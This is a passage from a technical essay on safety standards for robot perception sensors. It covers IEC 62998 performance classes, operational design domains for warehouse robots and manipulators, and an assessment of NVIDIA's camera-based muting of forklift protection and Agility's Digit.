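The process industry has the same problem with gas detectors, and it treats equipment failure separately from sensor coverage. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) describes a method that combines a system's probability of failure on demand with its sensor coverage and the effectiveness of its response. If a system fails on one demand in a thousand but its sensors cover only 90% of possible leaks, the system will miss about one leak in ten, nearly always while its equipment is working.

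Much of the pressure for a new document came from sensor makers who wanted to sell safety devices for outdoor use. Kidman writes in *Out in all weathers* (2019) that industry leaders, including his employer, the German company SICK, initiated the working committee, which began in 2016. In November 2019 the certifier TÜV Rheinland announced that it had certified SICK's outdoorScan3 laser scanner for outdoor use under the new specification, and called this a world first (Industrial Automation India, *Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use as per TS 62998*, 2019).

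### Performance classes

The engineer first derives a performance class for the sensor from a risk assessment of the application. *Ensuring the Safe Detection of Persons w/ 2D Lidar* (Nehrkorn and Glieden, 2019), a presentation by two SICK employees, shows how the six classes correspond to the older ratings.

| Sensor class | ISO 13849 | IEC 62061 (SIL claim limit) | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
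| A | PL a | | |
| B | PL b | | |
| C | PL c | 1 | SIL 1 |
| D | PL d | 2 | SIL 2 |
| E | PL e | 3 | SIL 3 |
| F | | | SIL 4 |

An engineer who needs a stopping function at performance level d therefore looks for a sensor of at least class D. IEC chose not to link the sensor classes to the device types in IEC 61496, to keep matters simple and prevent misuse.

According to Nehrkorn and Glieden, the manufacturer must print the PL or SIL on the label and must not print the class. This is simple for buyers, but two scanners can both carry "PL d" even if one manufacturer assessed detection in rain and the other only in a factory hall. To tell them apart, the buyer has to check the manual, where the manufacturer should list the standards used.

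### What the sensor has to detect, and in what conditions

The manufacturer next specifies the classes of object the sensor must detect, which can include whole people, parts of the body and things people bring with them, such as wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. An annex to IEC's specification gives the body sizes of children, whom IEC 61496 does not cover. The manufacturer then translates each class into physical properties. For a sensor that uses light, these include size, location, speed and reflectivity, and a test piece with the right properties can replace a person in tests.

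This translation works well for a laser scanner, which can detect a dark trouser leg that reflects enough light whether the person is standing or kneeling. It works much less well for a trained detector. The PROTECT detector tended to miss crouching workers even though they were easily large enough for the cameras to see, and a specification of size, speed and reflectivity can be complete without mentioning pose.

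The manufacturer has to specify the environmental conditions for normal operation and those in which the sensor must not fail dangerously. These can differ, because a scanner that stops a vehicle every few seconds in thick fog is safe but useless. Kidman calls this a conundrum for outdoor laser scanners, because the sensitivity that protects people also causes unnecessary stops.

In an example from Nehrkorn and Glieden, the limits include temperatures from −40 to +40 °C and rainfall of 6 millimetres a minute. Snow and fog have no numerical limits, and the manufacturer has to validate the sensor in those conditions with field tests. The example also lowers the limit for solar radiation from 1,120 to 700 watts per square metre, so a manufacturer can evidently narrow the conditions a sensor has to withstand. The outdoorScan3 works without errors in sunlight of up to 40,000 lux, according to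 Process Technology Online's *Safety laser scanner Outdoorscan 3 for outdoor use*. Full summer sun can exceed 100,000 lux, so anyone who installs the scanner needs to know where the manufacturer measures the 40,000 lux and how the scanner behaves above it.

### Missed detections as a number

IEC defines detection capability as a sensor's ability to detect within the limits of use specified by the manufacturer. A sensor loses detection capability when it fails to detect within those limits. If a scanner rated to 40,000 lux misses someone at 80,000, it has not lost its detection capability in this sense. Preventing an accident in that case is mainly up to the integrator, the company that builds the sensor into a machine and has to check that the limits suit the site.

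Within the limits, IEC 62998 caps how often environmental interference may cause a loss of detection. The caps apply in high demand mode, where the machine relies on the sensor more than once a year, and an annex lists the demand rates used to calculate them. Nehrkorn and Glieden describe two ways to comply. The manufacturer can show that the environment never causes a dangerous failure, or that losses stay below the cap at a defined demand rate.

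The sensor's output also has to be right often enough. Some sensors report a decision, such as whether somebody is in the zone, and must meet a minimum decision probability, which is the chance that the decision is correct. Others report a measurement, such as a distance, and must meet a minimum coverage probability, which is the chance that the true value lies within a stated interval around the reading. IEC sets both minimums in a single table. Nehrkorn and Glieden give an example for class B, a coverage probability above 1 − 10⁻⁵ at one demand per hour.

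A demand is a time when the sensor has to act, such as when a person walks up to a robot. At one demand an hour, one error in 100,000 demands is one error in 100,000 hours, which is also the upper limit on dangerous failures for performance level b. The example thus applies a limit meant for equipment failures to errors made by a working sensor. At ten demands an hour, the same hourly limit would allow only one error in a million demands.

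With this conversion, the nine-frame argument for the PROTECT arm partly holds. Kurzidem and colleagues cite IEC TS 62998-1 for their performance level. A four-in-a-million chance of missing someone in all nine frames is within the class B limit if that limit also applies to decisions, people approach once an hour, and the system needs only one group of frames per approach. Ten approaches an hour would require eleven frames. The calculation still assumes that the detector's misses are independent, which is doubtful.

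Sensors can also supply confidence information, which indicates how far the control system can trust a decision or measurement. If rain scatters a scanner's beam, for instance, the scanner could report lower confidence and the robot could slow down. According to IEC, a systematic fault should trigger the fault reaction, typically a stop, while an error should be reflected in the confidence information. A sensor that reliably reported its confidence would address NHTSA's concern that Tesla's system may not detect when glare has degraded its view.

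Reliable confidence information is hard to get from a trained detector. Detectors score each object they find, but neural networks can give high scores to wrong answers on images unlike their training data. And when a detector misses a person, it outputs no box and therefore no score. The developer would need a measure of confidence that the zone is empty, which is harder to estimate than confidence in a detected object.

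### Combining two sensors

The IEC calls a combination of two or more safety-related sensors a "sensor system" and uses "fusion" to mean combining their data. Before fusing the data, the integrator has to align the measurements in time and space. If the distance between a person and a robot is shrinking at 1.5 metres per second and one sensor lags the other by 0.05 seconds, their distance measurements will differ by 75 millimetres.

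Under IEC's specification, an integrator who combines sensors has to establish the properties of the combination again rather than simply carry over the separate sensors' ratings. These properties are the limits of use, detection capability, sensing zones, behaviour under environmental conditions, confidence information, performance class and response time. A table sets the highest class allowed for a system that fuses two sensors.

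Such a cap makes sense because two sensors often share a weakness. If fog causes the misses in both, the combination may be hardly better than either alone. IEC distinguishes redundancy (more than one means of performing a function) from diversity (different means of performing it). PROTECT's three cameras provide redundancy, and its motion detection program adds some diversity.

### Verification and validation

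Verification establishes that the sensor meets its specification, and validation establishes that it suits its intended use. IEC 62998 allows engineers to use analysis, including simulation, as well as physical tests. An annex sets requirements for the simulation models, and these requirements increase with the complexity of the sensor. The manufacturer must then include the limits and other results in the information for use.

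Tests alone can hardly demonstrate the class B figure, because showing with 95% confidence that a sensor misses fewer than one approach in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent approaches without a miss. For a laser scanner, analysis can provide most of the evidence. An engineer can measure how much light returns from the darkest specified object at the greatest specified distance, compare it with the noise and calculate the chance of a miss. An engineer cannot do this calculation for a learned detector, so its manufacturer needs far more test evidence to reach the same class.

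### A mail robot on a university campus

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2020), the technical report that forms Part 2, applies the method to a robot that carries mail between university buildings. IEC warns that the example isn't based on a comprehensive analysis, but the example shows the order in which the work is done.

The integrator begins with the intended use. The robot weighs 30 kilograms, follows a stored map and travels by day on smooth pavements at up to 0.7 metres per second. Rain may reach 10 millimetres an hour. Wheelchairs can enter the area but bicycles can't. Adults accompany children between 4 and 10, while older children may be alone. The integrator assumes that people move towards the robot at no more than 0.8 metres per second, half the walking speed in ISO 13855, because warning signals and other measures indicate that running is not allowed.

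Two zones surround the robot. The robot slows to 0.3 metres per second when someone enters the outer, safeguarded zone and stops when someone enters the inner zone. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, requires performance level b for this type of robot, so the sensor system must reach class B.

The integrator chooses three sensors, each suitable for level b. Two are laser scanners with a range of 7 metres and a viewing angle of 270 degrees. The third is a time-of-flight camera, which measures depth from the travel time of light and has a range of 4 metres. The scanners can detect an object 40 millimetres square that reflects 5% of the light and moves at up to 1.6 metres per second. All three sensors respond within 0.05 seconds.

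The system has to perform four functions using the sensors' combined data. It detects people and hazardous objects in the stopping zone, reports positions and speeds so that the robot can slow down or avoid a collision, and checks that there is a surface to drive on. It also supplies data for navigation, which is not a safety function.

The integrator then sets the safety requirements, describes the objects and lays out the zones. The example's figures allow a rough calculation of the outer zone. The robot needs 0.5 seconds to slow down and another 0.2 to stop, which comes to 0.75 seconds with the sensors' response time. If it brakes evenly, it travels about 0.32 metres in that time while the person walks 0.6. The outer zone must therefore reach at least 0.92 metres from the robot, before any allowance for outstretched arms or measurement error.

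After examining the environmental influences and specifying the confidence information, the integrator validates the system. Part 2 includes a test setup and sample measurement data for evaluating the coverage interval. To test a distance measurement, the integrator places an object at a known distance, takes many readings and measures their scatter. In Nehrkorn and Glieden's class B example, the measurement uncertainty is 40 millimetres. If the errors follow a normal distribution around the true distance and the standard deviation is at most about 9 millimetres, no more than one reading in 100,000 will fall outside that interval. A thousand readings are enough to estimate the standard deviation, but they provide little information about errors as rare as one in 100,000, such as a false distance caused by a reflection from a puddle. Finally, the integrator writes the information for use.

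Applying ISO 21448 would put more scrutiny on the assumed walking speed. A twelve-year-old who ignores the signs and runs at 3 metres per second covers 2.25 metres before the robot has stopped, so the outer zone would have to be nearly three times as deep. The child would also exceed the scanners' stated limit for object speed. In SOTIF terms, this is an insufficient specification activated by foreseeable misuse. The robot is light and slow, which limits the harm, but the sensor tests could all pass without revealing the problem.

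### Whether Part 3 covers learned algorithms

Early assessments under Part 1 showed that engineers needed more guidance on analysing sensors and using algorithms. Part 3, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), provides this guidance and lists the effects that the manufacturer must consider for each sensing method. For triangulation, which stereo cameras use to measure depth, these are repeating patterns and low contrast. A row of identical fence posts, for example, can lead the software to match the wrong points in the two images. For a moving sensor, the manufacturer must also consider how an object's physical properties change as the sensor moves. These effects are close to what ISO 21448 calls triggering conditions.

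Part 3 covers learned algorithms. It defines "machine learning model" and "training data", and it has separate flowcharts for algorithms based on requirements and algorithms based on training data. For each phase from design to integration and maintenance, its guidance addresses how algorithms can improve detection, make it more dependable or supply confidence information. IEC also notes that integrators can now obtain algorithms, or tools that generate them automatically, from cloud services.

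Part 3 covers AI in safety-related sensors, a subject that other machinery guidance avoids. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report on machine learning and ISO 12100, expressly excludes safety systems with AI, such as these sensors. Because of Part 3, it is a slight overstatement to say, as Kurzidem and colleagues did, that only the car industry had begun to address machine learning in safety-critical uses through specific standards.

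Still, Kurzidem and colleagues had good reason to use ISO/PAS 8800 for their development process. The clause on algorithms in Part 3 is only about ten pages long, and it also covers conventional tasks such as finding peaks in a signal. IEC's example of a machine learning model is a straight line fitted by linear regression, which is far simpler than a network that recognises people. Part 3 does not limit the class that a learned sensor may reach, but the manufacturer has to find the evidence for it.

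### Compared with ISO 21448

ISO 21448 and IEC 62998 both cover cases where a sensor misses a person even though nothing has broken. They differ mainly in what they count as the problem and how extensively the developer has to search for it.

| | ISO 21448 | IEC 62998 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection without a fault | Performance insufficiency | Insufficient systematic capability |
| Stated conditions | Operational design domain | Limits of use |
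| Causes to examine | Triggering conditions, including foreseeable misuse | Environmental influences, interfering objects, known effects of the sensing method |
| Wrong assumptions about use | Insufficient specification | A matter for the risk assessment and the choice of limits |
| Required performance | Acceptance criteria that the developer chooses and justifies | Performance class with minimum probabilities |
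| Known scenarios | Tests under clause 10 | Analysis, simulation and tests |
| Unknown hazardous scenarios | Evidence under clause 11 | No counterpart |
| After release | Field monitoring under clause 13 | Operation, maintenance and modification |

Systematic capability, a term from functional safety, measures confidence that a component is sufficiently free of systematic faults, such as design mistakes. IEC thus keeps missed detections within functional safety, whereas ISO created a separate field for them. IEC's approach gives a machine builder a familiar rating and a numerical target, which ISO 21448 lacks, but the target applies only within limits that the manufacturer has written down.

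Three elements of IEC 62998 come close to a search for unknown scenarios. Field tests in snow and fog can produce unexpected results. Under Part 3, an integrator or user may have to identify objects at the site that could interfere with detection. The most promising element is what IEC calls practical use, meaning use in real situations and events, which may be wider than the intended use. An integrator who watched the campus for a week might find students riding scooters through the mail robot's area, and so learn of a hazard that the intended use left out.

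None of this is equivalent to clause 11 of ISO 21448, because the integrator does not have to estimate how many hazardous scenarios remain undiscovered or show that their risk is acceptable. The integrator therefore has no basis for deciding whether a week of observation is enough. Part 1 also leaves out "proven in use" arguments, in which an engineer relies on a component's operating record. That is reasonable for a sensor, since its years in a warehouse are little guide to how it performs in snow. But long field experience is one of the few ways to find scenarios that nobody has imagined, and IEC 62998 offers no other way to use it as evidence.

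### The move to an International Standard

IEC is now turning Part 1 into a full International Standard. The committee responsible for the electrical side of machinery safety circulated the draft, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), on 6 February 2026, and voting closed on 1 May. The foreword lists six significant changes:

- requirements for controlling hazardous radiation from certain sensors
- requirements for hazards that arise from security vulnerabilities
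- an option to consider practical use when determining the required performance class
- clarification of how other objects nearby influence detection, in line with Part 3
- an account of how the document relates to functional safety standards and to standards for particular sensors
- provisions for models in design, integration, operation, maintenance and modification.

The option on practical use is the only one that moves towards ISO 21448, but it gives developers no target for unknown scenarios. Some changes outside the list may matter as much for learned perception. The draft makes Part 3 a normative reference, so at least some of its content becomes a requirement, possibly including the guidance on training data. It also drops a note that excluded software-only items from the definition of "failure", which removes one ground for arguing that a trained model cannot fail in the standard's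 sense. Finally, it removes from the scope the 2019 condition that the document applies only where standards for particular sensors fall short.

The draft lists ISO 26262 as a normative reference, as the 2019 version did, but not ISO 21448. The omission was understandable in 2019, when only a preliminary version of ISO 21448 existed, but by February 2026 the full standard was more than three years old. A machine builder can still choose to apply ISO 21448 alongside IEC 62998, as the PROTECT researchers did with ISO/PAS 8800, but the listed references do not require it.

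The committee has received the results of the vote. The draft's catalogue entry lists it as not published, with a publication date of 5 September 2027. The 2019 specification remains current until the new standard replaces it.

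## Warehouse robots: stating the conditions in which perception must work

IEC 62998 leaves the integrator to check that a sensor's limits of use suit the site. For a robot that drives through a whole warehouse, this check requires a description of the warehouse. The car industry already has a detailed format for such descriptions, the operational design domain (ODD).

### What carmakers put into a domain

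The British Standards Institution (BSI) published an early list of what a domain should contain in *PAS 1883:2020* (Khastgir, 2020), which sorts the conditions under three headings. Scenery covers everything that doesn't move, such as road types, lane widths, surfaces and junctions. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the automated vehicle itself, including its speed.

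Many entries in the domain have units. Developers state rainfall in millimetres an hour and give the period and area over which it is averaged, because a local burst can be much heavier than the average. Daylight means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1 lux. One limit can depend on another, so a vehicle might have a top speed of 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. Developers can write the domain as a checklist or as sentences that begin "we allow" or "we do not allow", but sentences express such dependencies better.

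Khastgir's worked example is a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The trial's domain allows wind of up to 15 metres per second and rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, and excludes ice and potholes. It also allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", a limit nobody can test because it doesn't specify a depth.

Under PAS 1883, a developer who names only a broad category of conditions has to handle everything in it. By the same rule, a robot maker who wrote only "indoor floors" would have to handle wet floors and floors covered in loose packaging.

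PAS 1883 contributed to the international standard ISO 34503, which distinguishes three domains (ISO, 2023). The operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions the system can handle. The target operational domain describes the place where somebody wants to use it. The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. BSI withdrew *PAS 1883:2020* in March 2025, and its successor, *PAS 1883:2025*, gives guidance on applying ISO 34503.

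### A domain for a mobile robot

Researchers have adapted the idea to ships, as *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes. Most of the automotive entries have warehouse counterparts, but two important conditions do not.

| Condition | Nearest automotive entry | What to state for a warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Drivable area surface | Material, slope, gaps, wetness and the resulting braking distance |
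| Aisle width | Lane dimensions | Clear space on each side of the robot and its load |
| Lighting | Illumination | Lowest and highest lux, and how fast the light changes near open doors |
| People | Types of traffic agent | Training, numbers, walking speed, postures such as kneeling |
| Clothing | None | Coats, hoods, high-visibility vests, protective suits |
| Traffic | Density, flow and types of traffic | Number and speed of forklifts and other robots |
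| Loads | None | Mass, height, overhang, wrapping |
| Connectivity | Communication and positioning | Longest gap in any message that safety depends on |

Khastgir's automotive scale for light is too coarse indoors. It places both an aisle at 200 lux and a corner at 20 lux between night and day, yet a camera-based detector may find people reliably in the aisle and miss them in the corner. Learned perception also requires an entry for clothing in the list of conditions. The PROTECT detector had trouble detecting people in fire protection suits, whereas a laser scanner can detect a person in any clothing that reflects enough light. PAS 1883 allows developers to add such entries.

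The condition of the floor affects how far ahead a robot must detect people. According to the American National Standards Institute, the standard for driverless trucks requires brakes that can stop the truck within the range of its personnel detection. Suppose a robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and takes 0.3 seconds to react. It travels 0.45 metres before it brakes, then another 0.75 metres while decelerating at 1.5 metres per second squared, for a total of 1.2 metres. If dust on the floor halves the deceleration, the total rises to 1.95 metres. A scanner that covers the first 1.6 metres is therefore enough on the clean floor but not on the dusty one.

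### A domain for a manipulator

The conditions that matter for a robot arm are those within a few metres of its base. According to BSI, the standard for industrial robot installations does not cover hazards from mobility when an arm is mounted on a driverless truck or another mobile platform. An arm on wheels therefore needs one domain for driving and another for handling.

The workspace is the volume the arm can reach plus a separation distance. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), from the German statutory accident insurers, calculates this distance for a three-dimensional sensor mounted above a robot, using a response time of 0.3 seconds and a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the sensor reliably detects objects 55 millimetres across, it can usually detect an upper arm, so the calculation only has to allow for a forearm and hand that have already reached through, and the distance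 is 973 millimetres. If the smallest object it reliably detects is 70 millimetres across, it can miss the whole arm, and the distance rises to 1,450 millimetres. At 200 millimetres, the distance is 1,580 millimetres. The size of the smallest object the sensor can reliably detect belongs in the domain, because increasing it from 55 to 70 millimetres moves the workspace boundary by almost half a metre.

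The conditions should also set limits on occlusion. A sensor above the arm can't detect what is under a box that somebody holds over the zone. DGUV solves this by extending the zone upwards in a cone to the sensor, so that the box itself counts as an intrusion. The zone's lower edge should be at most 200 millimetres above the floor, or 300 if a risk assessment supports it, because people can crawl underneath.

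The object set should state the size, mass, packaging and contents of everything the arm may handle, and the surface materials its cameras must perceive, such as clear film or polished metal. Contents matter even if the arm recognises and grips the package correctly. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* describes a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent at a New Jersey fulfilment centre in 2018. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. According to EHS Today, the robot worked as designed, but its safety system never accounted for what it was carrying, which in SOTIF terms is an insufficient specification.

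"People work nearby" is also too vague. DGUV reports that in tests with a simulated assembly job, cautious people kept extra distance from the detection zone, while others optimised their routes and accepted intrusions into the zone that hardly affected production. The domain description should state which tasks people do beside the arm, how often these tasks bring a hand into the zone, and in what posture.

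### Zones in ISO 3691-4

The revised ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023) covers driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots, and divides a site into zones. The manual for Omron's HD-1500, a mobile robot that carries up to 1,500 kilograms, shows how a manufacturer applies these zones.

| Zone | Meaning in ISO 3691-4 | Omron's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Operating hazard zone | Part of the operating zone where a person can be exposed to a hazard | Clearance under 500 mm, or no protection from detection devices; floor markings or signs, a speed set by the standard and extra warnings |
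| Restricted zone | Enclosed to keep out unauthorised people | Too little clearance, and detection devices can't protect people |
| Confined zone | Enclosed to keep everybody out | Fixed guards at least 2.1 m high; detection may be omitted at any speed |
| Public zone | Open to people without training | Not covered, because the standard excludes trucks for public zones |

These zones depend on who may be near the truck and whether they could get out of its way. ISO adds some conditions that resemble an operational design domain (ODD): the floor must be level, smooth and prepared, and freezers and extreme climates are outside the scope. But the zone definitions don't mention light or clothing, so an aisle belongs to the same zone day and night. That works for a laser scanner, which supplies its own light, but for a learned camera detector the aisle could be inside the ODD by day and outside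 it by night.

The zones can also be stricter than necessary. Control Engineering's *Ensuring AGV safety with standards compliance* points out that speed limits meant to protect people apply even when nobody is in the area. According to Pilz, the 2023 edition permits higher speeds in restricted zones after a detailed hazard analysis and extra measures. Operators who want higher speeds without fences have a reason to look for perception that can detect whether anyone is present.

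### Operating environments in R15.08

R15.08 is the American standard for industrial mobile robots. IFR's *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety* reports that the standard's committee decided to cover ground robots that plan their own routes and replan them around obstacles. According to ANSI, it is mainly for structured or semi-structured workplaces with trained people.

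The standard's three parts roughly match the three domains in ISO 34503. Under Part 1, the manufacturer documents a "specified operating environment", much like an ODD. A3, the trade association behind the standard, reaffirmed Part 1 in 2026 without technical changes. Part 2 covers integrating, configuring and customising robots for a site (Robotics & Automation News, *A3 unveils new safety standard for industrial mobile robot systems*, 2023). The site corresponds to the target domain. Under Part 3, which A3 (2026) published in April, the user manages changes in the "current operating environment".

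In ISO 34503, the current domain is what surrounds the vehicle right now, but in R15.08 it is something an organisation manages, for instance by repeating the risk assessment after moving a row of racks. Repeating the assessment works for racks, but is too slow when a lamp fails during a shift.

Part 2 requires a risk assessment of each site before installation. EHS Today lists potholes, overhead obstructions and tight passages among the things to ask about. Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues, in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, made a similar assessment for a small rover on a Montreal building site in 2021. They recorded the limits of the robot and its surroundings, including the ground, free space and visibility, before listing any hazards. Such a record becomes a usable domain once each entry has a limit and a response.

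### A sample domain for one warehouse

The domain below is for an imaginary warehouse where robots carry pallets from racks to packing stations at up to 1.5 metres per second. A safety scanner on each robot stops it when anything is within 1.6 metres of its path. A learned camera detector slows the robot when it finds people further away. The numbers are illustrative, and a real developer would have to support them with tests.

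| Condition | Limit | How a crossing comes to light | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Dry concrete; braking distance from full speed at most 1.0 m | Robot logs its braking; staff report spills | Top speed drops to 0.5 m/s until staff have cleaned the aisle |
| Aisle | At least 0.5 m clear on each side of robot and load | Scanner measures the gap | Speed drops to 0.3 m/s, with a warning sound |
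| Lighting | 150 to 1,000 lux | Light sensor on the robot | Speed drops to 0.5 m/s, without reliance on the camera |
| People | Trained adults; visitors only with an escort | Badge readers and staff | Robots in the hall stop |
| Clothing | Work clothes, winter coats and vests like those in the test set; no full-body suits | Supervisor who hands out the suits | Supervisor closes the aisle to robots |
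| Traffic | At most three manned forklifts, at up to 2 m/s | Radio tags on the forklifts | Robots wait in marked bays |
| Load | Up to 800 kg and 1.6 m high, no overhang | Scale and light barrier at the pick-up point | Robot does not take the load |
| Connectivity | A message from the fleet controller every second | Timer on the robot | Robot drives to the nearest bay at 0.5 m/s and stops |

The developer also has to specify when normal operation resumes. If the light fluctuates around 150 lux, a robot with a single threshold there will keep changing speed, so the developer might let the robot return to full speed only above 180 lux.

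Developers also need to test the limits in combination. Khastgir advises them to consider combined weather conditions, such as heavy rain with strong wind. The warehouse equivalent would be a dark coat, light at 150 lux and a floor that barely meets the braking limit. If each of the eight conditions has a good and a bad end, there are 2⁸, or 256, combinations.

A light sensor or a timer can check some of these limits continuously. Checking the clothing limit depends entirely on a supervisor, because a detector that fails to recognise a person in an unfamiliar suit can't warn that someone is wearing one.

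### The objection that a domain can't confine safety

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object to defining safety only within stated conditions. Such definitions worked as long as a human operator kept the machine within those conditions, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. Without an operator, this job falls to the machine by default. It must not start outside the stated conditions, and it must respond acceptably if a sudden event, such as an unforecast cloudburst, takes it out of them.

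Koopman and Widen consider it harder for a vehicle to recognise that it has exceeded its limits than to stop safely, though stopping safely can also be complex. A model can't easily recognise a safety-relevant feature that its training never captured. If the training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, the model may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. The worker is outside the conditions the model can handle, but the model has no means of detecting this. Koopman and Widen therefore drop the phrase "in a given environment" from their definition of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

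The objection has some support. As *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) notes, the real operating domain can be infinite and can change over time, so no list will cover it.

ISO 34503 already accepted in 2023 that, in practice, no operational design domain (ODD) will cover everything in the target domain. It therefore calls for an objective boundary and for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle leaves the ODD. PAS 1883 goes further and requires the system to monitor the conditions in its domain. But both documents exclude detailed monitoring requirements from their scope, so they give developers little help with monitoring, which Koopman and Widen consider the hardest part.

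Another approach is to define the operating domain so that the robot always has a safe way to leave it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* does this for remotely operated vehicles by making the domain depend on whether the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. This suits wheeled warehouse robots, which are slow and can usually stop where they are. Stopping isn't always harmless, as Koopman and Widen show with robotaxis that blocked emergency crews, and a stalled robot can block a fire exit. The larger difficulty is that a robot stops only if something has detected that it has left its domain.

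The best argument for relying on stated conditions in a warehouse is that the operator controls the site. A warehouse manager can decide when to clean the floor and, unlike a road authority, who enters and what they wear. Koopman and Widen's definition lets a safety case assign enforcement of the domain to human operators where appropriate, and R15.08 Part 3 gives the user a similar responsibility. However, EHS Today lists misplaced ladders and seasonal congestion among warehouse irregularities, and people are most likely to neglect rules when a site is busy.

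The objection is right by definition, because a robot that is safe only inside its domain is not safe if nothing keeps it there. How much this matters in a warehouse depends on the condition. For lighting, a cheap sensor solves most of the problem. For clothing and posture, the operator needs either strict control over people or a protective device that doesn't have to recognise them.

### NVIDIA's cameras around the forklift

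NVIDIA attempts such self-enforcement in Halos for Robotics, a package of hardware and safety software it launched in June 2026. One of its example applications is for autonomous forklifts that load trailers. Inside a trailer, the onboard sensors wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles, so the forklift crawls or stops. Fixed cameras around the dock are supposed to detect when it is safe to mute the onboard protection.

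A learned perception program detects and tracks people and vehicles in the camera images. It reports events, such as a worker entering the loading area or the forklift crossing a virtual line at the trailer entrance. Another program combines the reports from several cameras, passes on those with high confidence and discards late ones. Conventional logic on a separate safety processor makes the final decision. It mutes the forklift's protection when the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty, and reactivates the protection when a worker enters the area.

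A monitor also checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data. If a light fails or steam covers a lens, the logic restores the onboard protection. This is close to what Koopman and Widen ask for, and the fallback doesn't depend on the learned model. But the monitor may classify a scene as normal when a worker is wearing an unfamiliar suit, because the suit changes only a small part of the image, whereas dim light changes all of it. If the confidence threshold also applies to reports of people, the system could discard an uncertain detection of a worker and leave the protection muted.

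NVIDIA's *Robot Safety* calls the arrangement a virtual fence. Omron's instructions allow a robot to run without detection only in a confined zone behind guards 2.1 metres high. NVIDIA's cameras in effect turn the dock into a temporary confined zone, but they can only detect people entering, not keep them out as a physical fence would. If the protection takes a second to be restored after the cameras detect a worker, the worker walks 1.6 metres in that time, so the boundary has to be far enough from the trailer to allow for this.

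### Agility's human detection for Digit

Agility makes Digit, a humanoid robot for factories and warehouses, and is developing its own system for detecting people around the robot. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Full-stack safety system for physical AI* (2026) reports that Agility is integrating NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer and the Halos Core operating system layer into this system. Agility and NVIDIA plan to have NVIDIA's inspection lab examine Digit's safety-related software, AI components and cybersecurity before an outside body certifies the robot.

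The two companies name IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 among the standards for this examination, but not ISO 21448 or IEC 62998, which deal with cases where a working sensor misses a person. The companies can apply other standards too, but a certificate based on those three alone would provide little information about how often Digit overlooks a person.

A domain for Digit would have to combine the mobile robot's conditions with the manipulator's. It would also have to include responses besides stopping, because a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power.

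### What TÜV Rheinland and others inspected

NVIDIA describes the trailer-loading example as "a safety concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland". A safety concept sets out how a design is supposed to keep people safe. An inspector can check whether the concept is logically sound and covers the known failures, but this inspection does not certify a forklift at a particular dock. The other parts of the package varied in status when NVIDIA launched it.

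| Item | Status in June 2026 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trailer-loading example | TÜV Rheinland had inspected the safety concept | Certification of an installed system |
| IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor link | TÜV Rheinland was inspecting them for "certification readiness" | A completed certification for robots |
| Thor chip and Halos Core | TÜV SÜD had inspected them for ISO 26262 | Evidence about detecting people, which ISO 26262 does not cover |
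| NVIDIA's inspection lab | The US accreditation board ANAB had accredited it | Approval of any particular robot, which the accreditation does not give |
| Digit's human detection | Agility was still developing it | Lab inspection and third-party certification |

The lab inspects how other companies have integrated NVIDIA's own products and issues a certificate, which those companies then take to an outside certifier. The process is legitimate and can save the certifier work, but buyers could easily mistake the lab's certificate for the final one. Neither NVIDIA nor Controls, Drives & Automation reports how often the dock cameras or Digit fail to detect people.

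### Whether learned perception should carry a safety function

EHS Today argues that AI may plan routes and learn from repeated trips, but that a separate system with defined, verifiable logic should always be what stops the robot. Its reasons are that nobody fully understands how a learned system will behave in unusual cases, and that such a system has no true fail-safe. It compares the danger to a chatbot inventing facts, except that the robot's mistake moves a 3,000-pound vehicle. The comparison is loose, since a person detector doesn't write text, but the worry is sound, as PROTECT's missed detections showed.

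NVIDIA argues that fixed cameras can cover areas that onboard sensors can't see, such as around corners and behind pallets. It also argues that conventional protection stops robots when nobody is in danger, which costs money and gives staff a motive to bypass it. DGUV makes a similar point about detection zones that people repeatedly enter by accident.

NVIDIA's conclusion that "Safety and productivity are no longer in tension" is too strong. The forklift works faster because its protection is off, and whether that is safe depends on how often the cameras miss a worker. The design also satisfies EHS Today's demand for verifiable logic only in form. The logic on the safety processor may be simple enough to check completely, but its input is a learned model's classification of the area as empty.

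The two sides are partly arguing about different uses. NVIDIA also proposes cameras at blind corners, where they can slow a robot before its own sensors could detect anyone. Suppose a scanner misses one approaching person in 100,000 and a learned detector misses one in 100. If the detector can only slow or stop the robot, it improves safety, because a person goes unprotected only when both miss, which happens at most once in 100,000 approaches. If the detector can mute the scanner whenever it finds nobody, each of its misses also disables the scanner, and about one approach in 100 goes unprotected, a thousand times as many as with the scanner alone.

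Muting could still be acceptable where people rarely come near, but a detector that can mute the protection needs much stronger evidence than one that can only add caution. If a worker walks into a loading area once a week while the protection is muted, a detector that misses one person in 100 leaves someone unprotected about once in two years. At a company with fifty such docks, it happens about every two weeks. Most of those workers would come to no harm, because the forklift is deep in the trailer or they see it in time, but the operator would be relying on luck and alertness instead of a safety function.

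## Cleaning robots and the conditions that defeat lidar and cameras

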